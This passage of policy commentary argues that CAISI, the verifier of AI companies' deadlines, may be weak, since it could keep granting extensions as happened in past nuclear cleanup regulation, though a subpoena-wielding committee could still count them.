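The verifier might be the weakest part, as it was in the pit law. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and answers to a president who says that AI companies should police themselves. It could approve one extension after another, each with a published reason, and the companies would never miss a date. The nuclear cleanup ran roughly this way for decades. Unlike in the cleanup, the original date would stay on the record beside every new one, so a committee with subpoena power could count the extensions and ask who had requested them.
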